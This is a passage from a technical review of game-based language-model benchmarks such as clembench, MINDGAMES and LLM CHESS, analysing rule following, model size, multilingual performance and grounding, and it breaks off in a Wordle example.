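In the first clembench results, GPT-3 completed 28.81% of its Taboo episodes, GPT-3.5 completed 69.49% and GPT-4 completed 94.92%, but their quality scores ranged only from 72 to 76. Chalamalasetti and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had about the same knowledge of words, but that GPT-3.5 was better at following the prompt. They suggested that this came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely.

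They may well be right about obedience, but the evidence for equal knowledge is weak. GPT-3 completed only 17 of 59 rounds. The published mean and standard deviation fit only one combination of results, 13 wins on the first try and four losses, so GPT-3 never won with a second or third clue. It may have broken the rules in most of the longer rounds, in which case its quality score is based mainly on easy words.

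The explanation based on training also has a gap, because Chalamalasetti and colleagues list all nine models in their overview as instruction-tuned, meaning further trained on requests paired with suitable answers. The nine include Falcon-40B, which completed less than 1% of its episodes. They also include GPT-3, which the paper elsewhere calls a foundation model. That term usually means a model without such further training, but they tested the version text-davinci-003, which the overview lists as instruction-tuned. So the presence of instruction tuning can't account for the differences between models, although its amount and quality still could.

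Chalamalasetti and colleagues were somewhat surprised that GPT-4 did not reach 100% in Taboo, and they wondered whether rules of the form "don't say X" are especially hard to follow. They had only three aborted GPT-4 rounds to go on, so this was little more than a guess at the time. Later results from the word game Codenames, described below, make the idea more plausible.

In the drawing game, GPT-3.5 followed the rules better than the newer GPT-4, completing 97.5% of its 40 episodes compared with 77.5%. Chalamalasetti and colleagues read some of the transcripts and found that GPT-4 had put several turns' worth of instructions in one message. The results for mixed pairs support this. When GPT-3.5 gave the instructions, the pair completed 97.5% of episodes whichever model drew. When GPT-4 gave them, the pair completed 77.5% with GPT-4 drawing and 65% with GPT-3.5 drawing.

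GPT-4 drew much better grids when it completed an episode. Even if every aborted episode counted as zero, it would lead by 69 to 59. Its mistake was real, since a program that takes one instruction at a time can't use five. But it was a procedural mistake by a model that was good at the task, and the percentage played counts it the same as gibberish.

### Model size and fine-tuning

Larger models generally do better. Bhavsar and colleagues fitted a straight line to the clemscores of 20 models against the logarithm of their parameter count (parameters are the adjustable values inside a model). Size accounted for 57% of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.57$). Adding the amount of training data raised this to 67%. Some of the sizes were estimates, because several companies don't publish them.

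This regression uses the whole clemscore, so it does not show how much of the effect comes from following rules, but the results for individual games give a rough idea. Small models could already meet the format requirements of Taboo and Wordle, and the quality of play in these games improved only slowly with model size. In the drawing game, only larger models could follow the format or do the task.

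Bhavsar and colleagues also compared models that different developers had fine-tuned from the same base model. The table combines their clemscores with the two component scores that Beyer and colleagues published for the same models.

| Base model | Fine-tuned version | Played | Quality | Clemscore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Starling-LM-7B-beta | 30.89 | 21.25 | 6.56 |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 37.14 | 21.58 | 8.01 |
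| Mistral-7B | OpenChat-3.5-0106 | 52.57 | 32.52 | 17.10 |
| Mistral-7B | OpenChat-3.5-1210 | 51.19 | 35.60 | 18.22 |
| Mistral-7B | OpenChat-3.5 | 63.52 | 37.22 | 23.64 |
| Llama-2-70B | Llama-2-70B-chat | 7.14 | 11.31 | 0.81 |
| Llama-2-70B | Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 49.76 | 25.37 | 12.62 |
| Llama-2-70B | WizardLM-70B | 46.19 | 37.66 | 17.40 |
| Llama-2-70B | Sheep-Duck-Llama-2-70B | 41.19 | 52.20 | 21.50 |

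The original OpenChat-3.5 completed 64% of its episodes, while Meta's chat version of a model ten times as large completed 7%. Fine-tuning also affected completion and quality of play differently. Of the four Llama versions, Tulu completed the most episodes, but Sheep-Duck had the highest score because it played much better.

The developers used different data and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate which part of the fine-tuning mattered. Bhavsar and colleagues conclude that a good mix of chat and reasoning data helps. They also found that OpenChat got worse at the games over time, with the newest version scoring 6.5 points below the oldest. They suspect this was a side effect of OpenChat's developers giving mathematical reasoning its own prompt format. The later versions did better on other benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the decline.

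Model size still matters in 2026. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* reports the final evaluation of the LM Playschool Challenge, where the untrained Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters had public clemscores of 10.67, 26.66, 31.91 and 60.30. The older Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.53, less than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is half its size. But on kinds of games that the organisers had kept hidden, Llama scored 22.62 and the same Qwen model scored 17.99, so the order of two models can depend on which games are in the test.

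### How far open-weight models have caught up

In 2023, open models, which anyone can download, could hardly play the games. Beyer and colleagues tracked the clembench results over three runs, and the table shows the highest-scoring open and closed models. Closed models are available only through their developers' services.

| Run | Best closed model | Played | Quality | Best open-weight model | Played | Quality |
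|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 96.06 | 61.93 | Vicuna-13B | 13.58 | 31.25 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 97.22 | 62.64 | OpenChat-3.5 | 57.57 | 34.26 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 94.88 | 61.45 | Llama-3-70B | 80.72 | 43.50 |

In eleven months, the gap in the percentage played shrank from 82 points to 14. The gap in quality shrank only from 31 points to 18. Open-weight models first learned to stay in the game, and most of their early progress on the clemscore came from that. (Beyer and colleagues put the remaining gap in clemscore at 24.94 points. That number is actually the score of another model, Command R+, and the scores they list give a gap of 23.19.)

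The gap in clemscore was about as large in August 2026, when Hakimov and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 led Nemotron-3-Ultra by 23.6 points in English, though the games were different. The gap in general ability looks smaller. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since clemscore is the product of percentage played and quality, and a model that is moderately behind on both ends up far behind on clemscore. Nemotron's clemscore of 68.2 also means that it completed at least 68.2% of its episodes, five times Vicuna's figure from 2023.

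### Which games produce invalid moves

The largest recent collection of rule violations comes from a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes how 76 teams submitted 944 agents to play four games. An agent here is a language model together with whatever software its team put around it, so the error rates do not describe bare models. These are the results of the final stage:

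| Game | Games with an error | Main error | Consequence of an invalid move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% of 1,012 | None recorded | The program substitutes "cooperate" |
| Colonel Blotto | 8.5% of 1,491 | Badly formed troop allocation | One retry, then the game ends |
| Codenames | 38.6% of 879 | Illegal clue | The game ends at once |
| Secret Mafia | 50.3% of 882 | Invalid move | One retry; the program corrects some errors itself |

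The percentage for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players choose whether to cooperate or betray each other, is zero mostly because the program is lenient. The program for Codenames is at the other extreme and ends the game after a single bad clue. The percentages therefore depend on both how difficult the rules are and how strictly the program enforces them.

In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words on a shared board. All 339 recorded errors were illegal clues that directly gave away a hidden word, which fits the suspicion about "don't say X" rules in Taboo. The teams had plenty of time to work on this problem, since the first stage of the competition had produced errors in 85.4% of Codenames games. The agent from STARS, one of the leading teams, wrote code to check its moves before making them but still gave illegal clues in 17 of 69 games.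 In2AI, which used violations as feedback during training, reduced this to four of 69.

Secret Mafia is a hidden-role game for six players, who gradually drop out. The competition's organisers attribute its errors to agents acting on an outdated picture of the game. The clearest cases are 45 attempts to protect a player who was already out. In these, the action was allowed and the format was correct, but the agent had lost track of who was left. The other 399 errors appear only as "invalid moves", so the explanation is well supported for about a tenth of the total and plausible for the rest. Adding memory alone did not solve the problem. One team's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7% when it gave its agent a module for memory and deduction, and rose to 45% only after it trained the model on a stronger model's play.

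Errors also distort the results of players who don't make them, because an aborted game can count as a win for the opponents. The top-ranked agent among the small models made errors in four of its 130 Secret Mafia games, while at least one opponent made an error in 129 of them. In 61 games, an opponent's error ended the game. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual eight to twelve, so players had little time to deceive or detect anyone. As a rule of thumb, the organisers suggest that if more than about 30% of games contain an error and the typical aborted game ends before half its normal length, a high rank mainly shows that an agent survived its opponents' mistakes.

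### Chess against a random opponent

A more controlled way to separate instruction following from skill is to use a very weak opponent. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had each model play 30 games against a program that picks its legal moves at random. On each turn, the model could request the board, request the list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it gave three invalid answers in a row or used ten exchanges without moving. A player who knows nothing about chess could avoid both kinds of loss by copying moves from the list.

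Models without training in reasoning lost 71.9% of their games by failing to follow the procedure, compared with 24.4% for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The random opponent checkmated the first group in only 2.8% of games and the reasoning models in none, so almost every loss came from these failures. The averages cover 44 models and leave out more than ten others that scored zero, often for the same reason.

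A model could avoid fatal errors and still play chess badly. Qwen2.5-Max made none in its 30 games, but it drew 29 and lost the other to a player that moves at random. OpenAI's o3, set to medium reasoning effort, won all 30 of its games. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

In one variant, Kolasani and colleagues put the board and the legal moves directly into the prompt, so the model only had to make a move. This raised o4-mini's score at low reasoning effort from 73.3 to 96.7, where 50 means as many wins as losses. The rules of chess and the opponent were the same, so some of what looks like weak play in such a test is trouble operating the interface.

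### Obeying the rules and playing differently

Following every rule does not determine how a model plays. In *LUDOBENCH*, Jain and Kumar (2026) gave six models 480 positions from the board game Ludo and asked which piece to move. They explained the rules but did not list the legal moves, so the models had to work them out. When a model chose an illegal move, they recorded the error before substituting a legal one, so that the results separated rule following from strategy.

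DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku both chose illegal moves less than 1% of the time, but they played differently in ways that a count of rule violations would miss. When they rolled a six, Haiku moved a piece already on the board 95% of the time, while DeepSeek-Chat brought out a new piece 88% of the time. When they could either capture an opponent's piece or bring one of their own home, DeepSeek-Chat always captured, while Haiku brought its piece home 88% of the time.

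Neither style was clearly better. Jain and Kumar compared the models' choices with those of a search program that considers possible dice rolls and opponents' replies. Each of the six models made the same choice as the program 40% to 46% of the time. They call the remaining choices suboptimal, which is a little strong because the program looks only two moves ahead and won just 59% of its games against a simple player that follows a fixed scoring rule.

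The errors in Ludo depended heavily on the position. Qwen-2.5-7B chose illegal moves 39% of the time overall, but never in the three categories of positions with a six. A six allows pieces to leave their starting area, so probably fewer of the possible answers are illegal. Qwen-Plus almost never chose illegal moves except near the end of the board, where a piece needs an exact roll to get home and 43% of its choices were illegal. An average error rate can hide one rule that a model regularly breaks, or can reflect how many of the positions allowed for errors.

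### Other reasons for an aborted game

A low percentage played sometimes reflects refusals to play rather than a failure to understand the rules. Bhavsar and colleagues point out that an answer beginning "As an AI model, I can't" counts as a failure to follow the format. They don't consider this unfair, because none of the games involves anything unsafe. That is reasonable for judging whether a model is usable as a player, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have followed the rules.

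A model can also lose access to the rules. The models of 2023 could take in only a limited amount of text, and some wrote very long answers. Chalamalasetti and colleagues warn that if the start of the conversation gets cut off, the instructions are lost with it. An answer can also reach its length limit before it contains a move. And a model may follow a format when prompted in English but not when prompted in Turkish.

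In the private/shared game, the player must use one tag to answer a travel agent and another to answer the game master, and most aborts happened because the parser found the wrong tag. Chalamalasetti and colleagues found that a vague reprompt, such as "Please answer this question carefully", sometimes produced the right tag without mentioning the mistake. A model that can correct itself without a hint has presumably understood the rule but applied it unreliably. The number of reprompts the designer allows may therefore determine whether the episode counts as played.

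Repeated tests of the same model suggest how much such details matter. With the corrected rules and new instances of May 2024, Mistral-7B-Instruct completed 37.14% of its episodes, up from 12.86%, while Yi-34B-chat fell from 63.76% to 40.86%. GPT-4 barely changed, from 97.22% to 94.88%. The published scores don't isolate the parser's effect, but middling percentages from that period are less reliable than very high ones.

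A high percentage can also mislead if the model has practised the games. After training, the 2-billion-parameter model in *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* was much better at following the instructions of games it knew, but not those of new ones. It completed 78.63% of the public episodes, up from 27.22%, but only 33.08% of the episodes from unfamiliar kinds of games, slightly down from 35.19%. Its score on IFEval, a general test of instruction following, also dropped.

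## What description games show about language understanding

Playing well takes more than following the rules. In Taboo and the grid games, one player has to describe something to a partner who can't see it. In private/shared, the player has to keep track of what the partner has already learned. This should take some understanding of language. Because "understanding" is a vague word, Schlangen divided it into parts so that designers could argue about which part a game tests.

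### Schlangen's account of understanding

Schlangen writes about *situated* language understanding, which means understanding what someone says in a shared situation rather than a text on a page. On his account, someone who understands builds and maintains five kinds of representation.

| Representation | What it covers | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language | What words and constructions mean | Rarely |
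| World | Concepts, how they relate, and how familiar events usually go | Rarely |
| Situation | The things and events at hand, or the ones under discussion | Constantly |
| Discourse | What people have said so far and how it fits together | Constantly |
| Agent | What each participant believes, wants and intends, including what they think of each other | Constantly |

(Schlangen calls the first of these a "language model". He means knowledge of a language, not a program like GPT.)

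Four processes tie these representations to the conversation. In *incremental processing*, the listener updates them as each word arrives. *Conversational grounding* means reaching a shared understanding, as when Schlangen's furniture-building robot can't tell which drawer its owner means and shouts back "Which one". *Multimodal grounding* connects words with visible things and gestures, so that "the other one" picks out a particular screw. *Incremental learning* is whatever people learn during the conversation. When the owner asks for the torx, the robot hands over a tool and checks whether that is what a torx is. Schlangen would expect a robot with real understanding to use the word later.

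Every game requires a little of the discourse representation, because earlier moves limit later ones, and a little of the agent representation, because the player has to adopt the goal in the prompt. Chalamalasetti and colleagues argue that Taboo mainly tests the link between language and world knowledge. They connect the reference and drawing games with the situation representation and multimodal grounding, and the private/shared game with the agent representation and conversational grounding.

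Others divide the games more coarsely. Momentè and colleagues call Taboo verbal and the drawing game visuospatial, a distinction they take from psychological models of working memory. In their 2026 study of 30 languages, Hakimov and colleagues put Taboo under lexical and world knowledge and the two grid games under grounded reference. So there is some agreement that describing a word and describing a grid are different skills.

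### Taboo and rare words

Chalamalasetti and colleagues show a round of Taboo in which the describer must convey "street" without saying "road", "asphalt" or "drive". It describes a place where cars and people share the same space, and its partner immediately answers "Street", earning the full 100 points. The clue would fit a car park equally well. The guesser probably succeeded in part because "street" is an ordinary answer.

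The results for words of different frequency fit this reading. These are the 2023 quality scores of three models, each playing with itself:

| | Common words | Medium | Rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 71.9 | 73.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.7 | 72.7 | 56.7 |
| Claude 1.3 | 77.3 | 75.0 | 56.7 |

Word frequency had no clear effect on the percentage played, so the models followed the rules about equally well with rare and common words, and the decline was mostly in content. Each score is based on only 11 to 19 completed rounds, but all three models did worse on the rare words than on the common ones.

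Chalamalasetti and colleagues explain this through the describer. A model has seen a common word in many contexts, so it can point to the most familiar one or try several. They find the effect slightly counterintuitive all the same, because models this large should have room to store rare words too. The guesser offers another explanation. A sensible guesser weighs how well a word fits the clue against how likely the word was in the first place:

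$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{clue}) \propto P(\text{clue} \mid \text{word})\, P(\text{word}).$$

When a clue is vague, the second factor makes common words more likely guesses, so the guesser chooses a more familiar synonym over a rare target, even if it knows both words.

The results from mixed pairs don't show which player is responsible. On the 20 rare words, GPT-4 won 15 rounds when paired with itself, and GPT-3.5 won nine. Mixed pairs won nine rounds when GPT-4 described and eight when GPT-3.5 did. Replacing one GPT-3.5 player with GPT-4 therefore brought no extra wins on these words, though this is partly because some rounds were aborted.

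In 2026, *Don't Say It!* tested two small open-weight models on Taboo in Italian and found that they were still well below human level as guessers. The study also compared several ways of keeping a describer from using the forbidden words, including instructions in the prompt, restrictions on the words the model could produce, and changes to its internal representations. The methods varied greatly in how closely obeying the rule went together with good descriptions, so a describer that never breaks the rule may still give poor clues.

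### The reference game

In the reference game, player A describes one of three grids in a single expression, and player B answers "first", "second" or "third" to identify it. Each grid has five by five cells, some of them filled with an X. The episode scores 100 if B is right and 0 otherwise, so random guessing would average 33.

GPT-3 scored 36 in 2023, about what guessing would give. Claude 1.3 scored highest, at 82.5, but led GPT-4 by only three episodes out of 40.

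The transcripts make that lead look odd. Chalamalasetti and colleagues found that Claude wrote "Filled as cross" for 72.5% of the targets and used only six different expressions in total, compared with 29 for GPT-4. For one target, a hollow square, GPT-4 wrote "Filled as a square frame" and Claude wrote "Filled as cross", and player B chose the right grid in both games. The researchers conclude that Claude could follow the instructions but could not adapt its description to the target.

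Player B couldn't have kept finding the right grid by its position, because Chalamalasetti and colleagues shuffled the grids. It more likely benefited from how they made the two wrong grids, which was by emptying some of the target's filled cells. The target was therefore always the fullest of the three and usually the most regular, so a player could win by picking the neatest shape without using the description. If B did this, Claude's score of 82.5 is weak evidence of its ability to describe anything.

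Claude did better when the wrong grids differed more from the target, with 90% correct when they were made with up to four edits and 75% with up to two. GPT-4 scored 75% in both cases. The prompt illustrates the task with a T-shaped grid and the expression "Filled as T", and the weaker models Falcon, Koala, Vicuna and Open-Assistant all repeated that expression for the hollow square.

### The reference game in nine languages

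The reference game is easy to translate, because the grids stay the same. Beyer and colleagues asked native speakers to translate the prompts and expressions into eight languages besides English, and then had six models play in all nine. The percentages correspond to 180 episodes per model and language. Three of the models had these results in 2024:

| Language | GPT-4 Turbo played | GPT-4 Turbo quality | Claude 3 Opus quality | Llama-3-70B quality |
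|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 87.2 | 77.2 | 62.8 |
| German | 100 | 85.6 | 71.1 | 58.3 |
| Italian | 100 | 89.4 | 72.2 | 66.7 |
| Japanese | 100 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 56.1 |
| Portuguese | 100 | 81.1 | 73.3 | 60.6 |
| Chinese | 72.8 | 88.6 | 68.9 | 68.9 |
| Turkish | 100 | 50.0 | 58.9 | 45.0 |
| Turkmen | 98.3 | 75.1 | 61.1 | 36.1 |
| Telugu | 99.4 | 35.2 | 52.2 | 45.3 |

Claude and Llama-3-70B completed at least 99.4% of their episodes in all nine languages. If Beyer and colleagues had reported only the percentage played, both models would have looked equally good in every language, but the quality scores fell in Turkish, Turkmen and Telugu. The clearest example is GPT-4 in Telugu, which followed the format almost perfectly but picked the right grid about as often as a random guesser would. In Chinese, GPT-4 broke the format in over a quarter of the episodes but played the others as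 well as it did in English.

Small models often failed to complete episodes. Llama-3-8B completed every episode in Chinese but none in Turkish, and OpenChat completed none in Turkish, Turkmen or Telugu.

With 180 episodes, chance alone can easily move a score by about five points, which is enough to explain most of the differences between English and the other large European languages. The drop in Telugu is far too big to be chance. GPT-4's low score in Turkish is harder to explain, because it did far better in Turkmen, which has much less text to learn from. The wording of the translation could be responsible. Beyer and colleagues left a closer analysis to later work.

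Hakimov and colleagues (2026) note that translating a game changes only its interface, and that the program still stores which grid is the target. But a confusing prompt can lower the score.

### Playing against oneself in another language

A low score in Telugu could mean that the model can't describe grids in Telugu, or that it thinks less well in that language. *Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) examines the second possibility with games that don't require any description. Two copies of one model play against each other in different languages, such as English and Hebrew. The board, cards and legal moves are identical, so a model whose skill doesn't depend on language should win equally often in both.

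They used six games from TextArena, including Tic-Tac-Toe, Nim, Kuhn Poker (a tiny version of poker with very few cards) and Colonel Blotto, in which players divide troops among battlefields. The languages were English, Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hebrew, Malay and Chinese, and native speakers checked the translations. Three open-weight models with about four billion parameters played 518,400 games in total. For languages $A$ and $B$, Cheng and colleagues calculated the margin

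$$\Delta(A, B) = \frac{W_A - L_A}{N},$$

where $W_A$ and $L_A$ are the wins and losses of the copy playing in $A$, and $N$ is the number of games. Each language moved first in half of them. The margin runs from −1 to 1, and equal skill would give about 0.

English was the strongest language on average for all three models, and Hebrew was always among the weakest. To measure how much language mattered, Cheng and colleagues averaged each language's margins against the other seven and subtracted the lowest average from the highest. This gap, which could be at most 2, averaged 0.28 across the games for Google's Gemma 4, 0.54 for Qwen3 and 0.56 for Ministral 3. Colonel Blotto had the largest gaps, with 1.48 for Qwen3, and Kuhn Poker had the smallest.

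These margins reflect both skill and rule following, which clembench measures separately. A player that makes an invalid move gets one chance to correct it before losing the game, so some of the gap may come from badly formed answers. Nim gives clearer evidence about skill because it has a known winning strategy. Qwen3 and Ministral 3 mentioned this strategy, and opened with the right move, much less often in Arabic and Hebrew. When they did mention it in these languages, they had usually switched to Latin script at some point while reasoning during that game. They had evidently learned the strategy but could not reliably use it in every language.

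In another test, Cheng and colleagues left the game in German, Gemma's weakest language for Tic-Tac-Toe, and had it reason in English. Its average margin rose from −0.22 to 0.20. With both the game and the reasoning in English it was 0.25, so the change made up

$$\frac{0.20 - (-0.22)}{0.25 - (-0.22)} \approx 89\%$$

of the difference. In SimpleTak, a game about connecting two sides of a board, the same change made up about 60%. Gemma could therefore read the German well enough, and most of its trouble arose in the reasoning that followed. The same could be true of some low scores in the reference game, though nobody has shown it for Telugu. These are also small models, and larger ones may depend less on the language.

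### The drawing game

In the drawing game, player A sees a five-by-five grid that contains some letters and has to tell player B, step by step, how to reproduce it. B starts with an empty grid and returns an updated one after each instruction. The game ends when A writes "DONE", or after 25 turns.

Unlike the reference game, it gives partial credit. The quality score is the *F1 score*, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the cells B filled that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of the target's filled cells that B got right):

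$$F_1 = 100 \cdot \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

One target in Chalamalasetti and colleagues has an R in every cell of the first and third columns. GPT-4 described it in two instructions, one for each column. GPT-3.5 began by asking for an R in the first, third and fifth columns of the first row. If B had carried that out exactly and the game had stopped there, the two grids would have looked like this:

```
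Target         Drawn
R . R . .      R . R . R
R . R . .      . . . . .
R . R . .      . . . . .
R . R . .      . . . . .
R . R . .      . . . . .
```

Two of the three cells that B filled are correct, so $P = 2/3$. The target has ten filled cells, so $R = 2/10$. The score is then

$$100 \cdot \frac{2 \cdot \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{2}{10}}{\frac{2}{3} + \frac{2}{10}} \approx 31.$$

Half of the 40 targets were compact, with a pattern such as an M or three full columns, and half were random. These were the F1 scores in 2023:

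| Gives instructions | Draws | F1, compact | F1, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 88.6 | 76.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 63.4 | 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 58.4 | 62.3 |

The player who gives the instructions affects the score most. On compact grids, GPT-3.5's score rose by 30 points when GPT-4 gave the instructions, but by only five when GPT-4 did the drawing. GPT-3.5 could therefore follow good instructions for a pattern but could not write them. On random grids, it also did somewhat worse as the drawer.

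GPT-4 used the patterns. When paired with itself, it changed an average of 4.5 cells per turn on compact grids and 1.6 on random ones. Chalamalasetti and colleagues hoped to see this, since a player who recognises a column can describe it in a single turn. But partial credit makes the results look better than they are, because for many practical instructions one error would be a failure. GPT-4 reproduced the whole grid in 18 of its 31 completed episodes, and GPT-3.5 in only two of 39.

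### Keeping track of what the partner knows

In one scenario of private/shared, the model plays a customer who wants to book a trip. Its prompt lists five details: origin, destination, means of transport, class and date. A program plays the travel agent and asks for them one at a time. Before the first question and after every answer, the game master asks the model, for each detail, whether the travel agent knows it yet. The right answer changes from no to yes once the customer has given the detail.

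A game with $n$ details has $n + 1$ rounds of these probes, so $n(n+1)$ probes in total. The travel, job interview and restaurant versions have five details and 30 probes each. Two abstract versions, in which the details are numbers assigned to letters or things assigned to places, have 110 and 240 probes.

If the customer reveals each detail only when asked, exactly half of the right answers are yes. A model that always says no would therefore get half the probes right without keeping track of anything. To correct for this, Chalamalasetti and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed accuracy $p_o$ with the accuracy $p_e$ expected by chance:

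$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

With half the answers yes, $p_e$ is one half whatever the model's own mix of answers, so $\kappa = 2p_o - 1$. The quality score is the harmonic mean of $\kappa$ and the slot-filling accuracy $s$, the share of details that the model gave correctly:

$$q = 100 \cdot \frac{2 s \kappa}{s + \kappa},$$

with any negative $\kappa$ set to zero. A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so a model can't make up for poor tracking by answering the travel agent well. GPT-4 gave every travel detail correctly and got 91% of the probes right. That makes $\kappa = 0.82$ and the score about 90.

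Across all five versions, GPT-4 and Claude gave the right details almost every time and lost most of their points on the probes. Only two of GPT-4's 49 episodes and one of Claude's 50 were flawless.

Their most common mistake was to treat something they had already said as still private. In one episode GPT-4 told the questioner that the number for the letter d was 4333, but when the game master asked whether the questioner knew that number, GPT-4 answered no. Claude made this mistake so often in the job interviews that its $\kappa$ was only 0.38, compared with 0.97 in the version with numbered letters. In three of the versions, GPT-3.5 tended to make the opposite mistake of treating private information as already shared, and in one travel episode it changed its answer several times about whether the agent knew the destination.

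A player can avoid these errors without imagining another mind. Everything the travel agent knows about the trip is in the conversation, so a player can answer each probe by checking whether the detail has come up. The agent never forgets anything, misunderstands an answer or holds a false belief. A high score therefore shows that a model can keep accurate records of a conversation, but not that it represents what someone else believes.

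The bias towards "private" may come from the prompt, which states at the start that the questioner does not know the details yet. A model would make this mistake if it relied too heavily on that statement and too little on the later conversation. GPT-3.5's inconsistent answers are partly excusable because the game master removes each probe from the conversation before the next one, so the model can't see what it answered earlier. But the conversation only ever adds information, so a model that interpreted it reliably would still answer consistently.

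In one job interview, Claude was asked about its other skills and replied that it had excellent communication skills, was fluent in English and German, and knew Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Some of these skills were not in the details it had received. Chalamalasetti and colleagues suspect that such questions draw out the kind of answer people give in real interviews. In Schlangen's terms, Claude's knowledge of the world overrode the situation in front of it.

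### Newer scores on the text games

Newer models play these games much better than those of 2023. But o3-mini, the best model that Schlangen and colleagues reported in 2025, still scored below the benchmark's designers on Taboo, reference, drawing and Wordle, with an average quality of 82.2 against the designers' 86.9.

For 2026, GPT-5.4's English clemscore implies an average quality of at least 91.8 over the 14 games that Hakimov and colleagues used, which include Taboo, reference and drawing. Even if it played the other 11 perfectly, it must have averaged at least 62 on these three. Its actual average on them is probably much higher, since it is unlikely to have played all the others perfectly. The clembench site does not list private/shared among its current games, so it has no obvious follow-up to the early results on tracking a partner's knowledge.

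### Games with real images

A grid of typed characters is a poor substitute for something to look at. Hakimov, Abdullayeva and colleagues (2024), in *Using Game Play to Investigate Multimodal and Conversational Grounding*, adapted the method to models that accept images. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Two Giraffes in a Dirt Field*.) They used three kinds of game:

- The reference game, now with photographs, computer-generated scenes, pictures of grids, and boards covered in *pentominoes*, which are puzzle pieces made of five squares.
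- MatchIt, in which each player sees one picture, and the two have to find out by description and questions whether they have the same one. Both must answer correctly.
- A map game for one player, who moves through connected rooms and sees a photograph of each. The player has to find a certain kind of room or visit them all.

These are the results for six of the 18 models. The last two columns are averages over three versions of the map game.

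| Model | Clemscore | MatchIt quality | Reference quality | Map played | Map quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.8 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 92.2 | 85.9 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 80.0 | 80.4 | 74.9 | 97.1 | 85.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68.2 | 81.7 | 47.2 | 98.9 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.7 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 80.0 | 51.6 |
| InternVL2-26B | 37.5 | 93.3 | 34.3 | 49.6 | 50.9 |
| InternVL2-76B | 33.8 | 90.0 | 34.4 | 24.7 | 61.5 |

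The best open-weight model, InternVL2-26B, trailed the best closed one by 43 points. Much of that gap comes from the map game, which makes up three fifths of the score because its three versions count separately. The open models often walked in circles in that game until they reached the limit of 20 turns. But they also did no better than chance in the reference game, where they followed the format well.

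MatchIt separates the models much less, and InternVL2-26B even had the highest score. The game is fairly easy, since only a third of the pairs are identical and two players who always answered "different" would win about two thirds of their episodes. The game master also tells the players when to describe and when to ask, so they have little strategy to work out.

Hakimov and colleagues were surprised at first by how well the GPT-4 models did in the reference game. They had designed it to test *contrastive* description, which mentions whatever sets the target apart from the other two pictures. For example, "the one without cars" would be enough if the others have cars. In the transcripts, the models rarely did this and instead wrote a caption of the target so detailed that it fitted nothing else. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 used 27 tokens per description on average, about twice as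 many as Claude or Gemini.

A long caption does get the partner to the right photograph, but the score measures the ability to describe a picture more than the ability to choose what a partner needs to hear. The strategy failed on the pentomino boards, where every model did badly. The three boards differ only in small details, and the pieces have no everyday names. Hakimov and colleagues suspect that the part of the model that processes images could not tell the shapes apart. If so, a model could fail on these boards however well it uses language.

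Text versions of the same games help to separate the two. In the text version of the map game, the game master names each room instead of showing a photograph, and almost every model did better. But seeing was only part of the difficulty. When the target room was three or more moves away, no model found it every time. To get there, a player has to remember which rooms it has already tried. In the reference game, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did better when the grids were typed characters, while Claude 3 and the older GPT-4 did better with pictures.

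## What guessing games show about working towards a goal

Unlike description games, which can end after one good message, guessing games usually take more than one because the first prompt doesn't contain enough information to find the answer. The player has to choose moves that reveal information, interpret the replies and keep track of which answers are still possible. This makes guessing games a fairly direct test of goal-directed behaviour, since many good moves only help the player later.

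### One round of Wordle

In Wordle, the player has six guesses to find a five-letter word. After each guess, the game master marks every letter green (in the right place), yellow (in the word, but elsewhere) or red (not in the word). In an example from Chalamalasetti and colleagues, the target is "apple" and the player guesses "alone", so the game master marks A and E green, L yellow, and O and N red.

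Let $C_t$ be the set of words that are still possible before guess $g_t$, and let $f(g, w)$ be the colours that guess $g$ would get if the target were $w$. If the real target is $w^*$, the feedback reduces the set to

$$C_{t+1} = \{\, w \in C_t : f(g_t, w) = f(g_t, w^*) \,\}.$$

The clembench version starts with a list of 2,309 possible targets. After "alone", the word must begin with A, end with E, have an L in third or fourth place, and contain no O or N. Suppose for simplicity that only five words fit: agile, aisle, amble, ample and apple. A good second guess is one whose colours would divide these five as finely as possible. If $p_k$ is the share of them that would produce colour pattern $k$, the guess brings in an average of

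$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

bits of information, where one bit is enough to halve the set.

| Second guess | How its colours divide the five words | Bits | Could it win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone (again) | No division | 0 | no |
| Angle | Agile / the other four | 0.72 | no |
| Aisle | Aisle / agile / amble, ample, apple | 1.37 | yes |
| Ample | Ample / apple / amble / agile, aisle | 1.92 | yes |
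| Stump | Each word separately | 2.32 | no |

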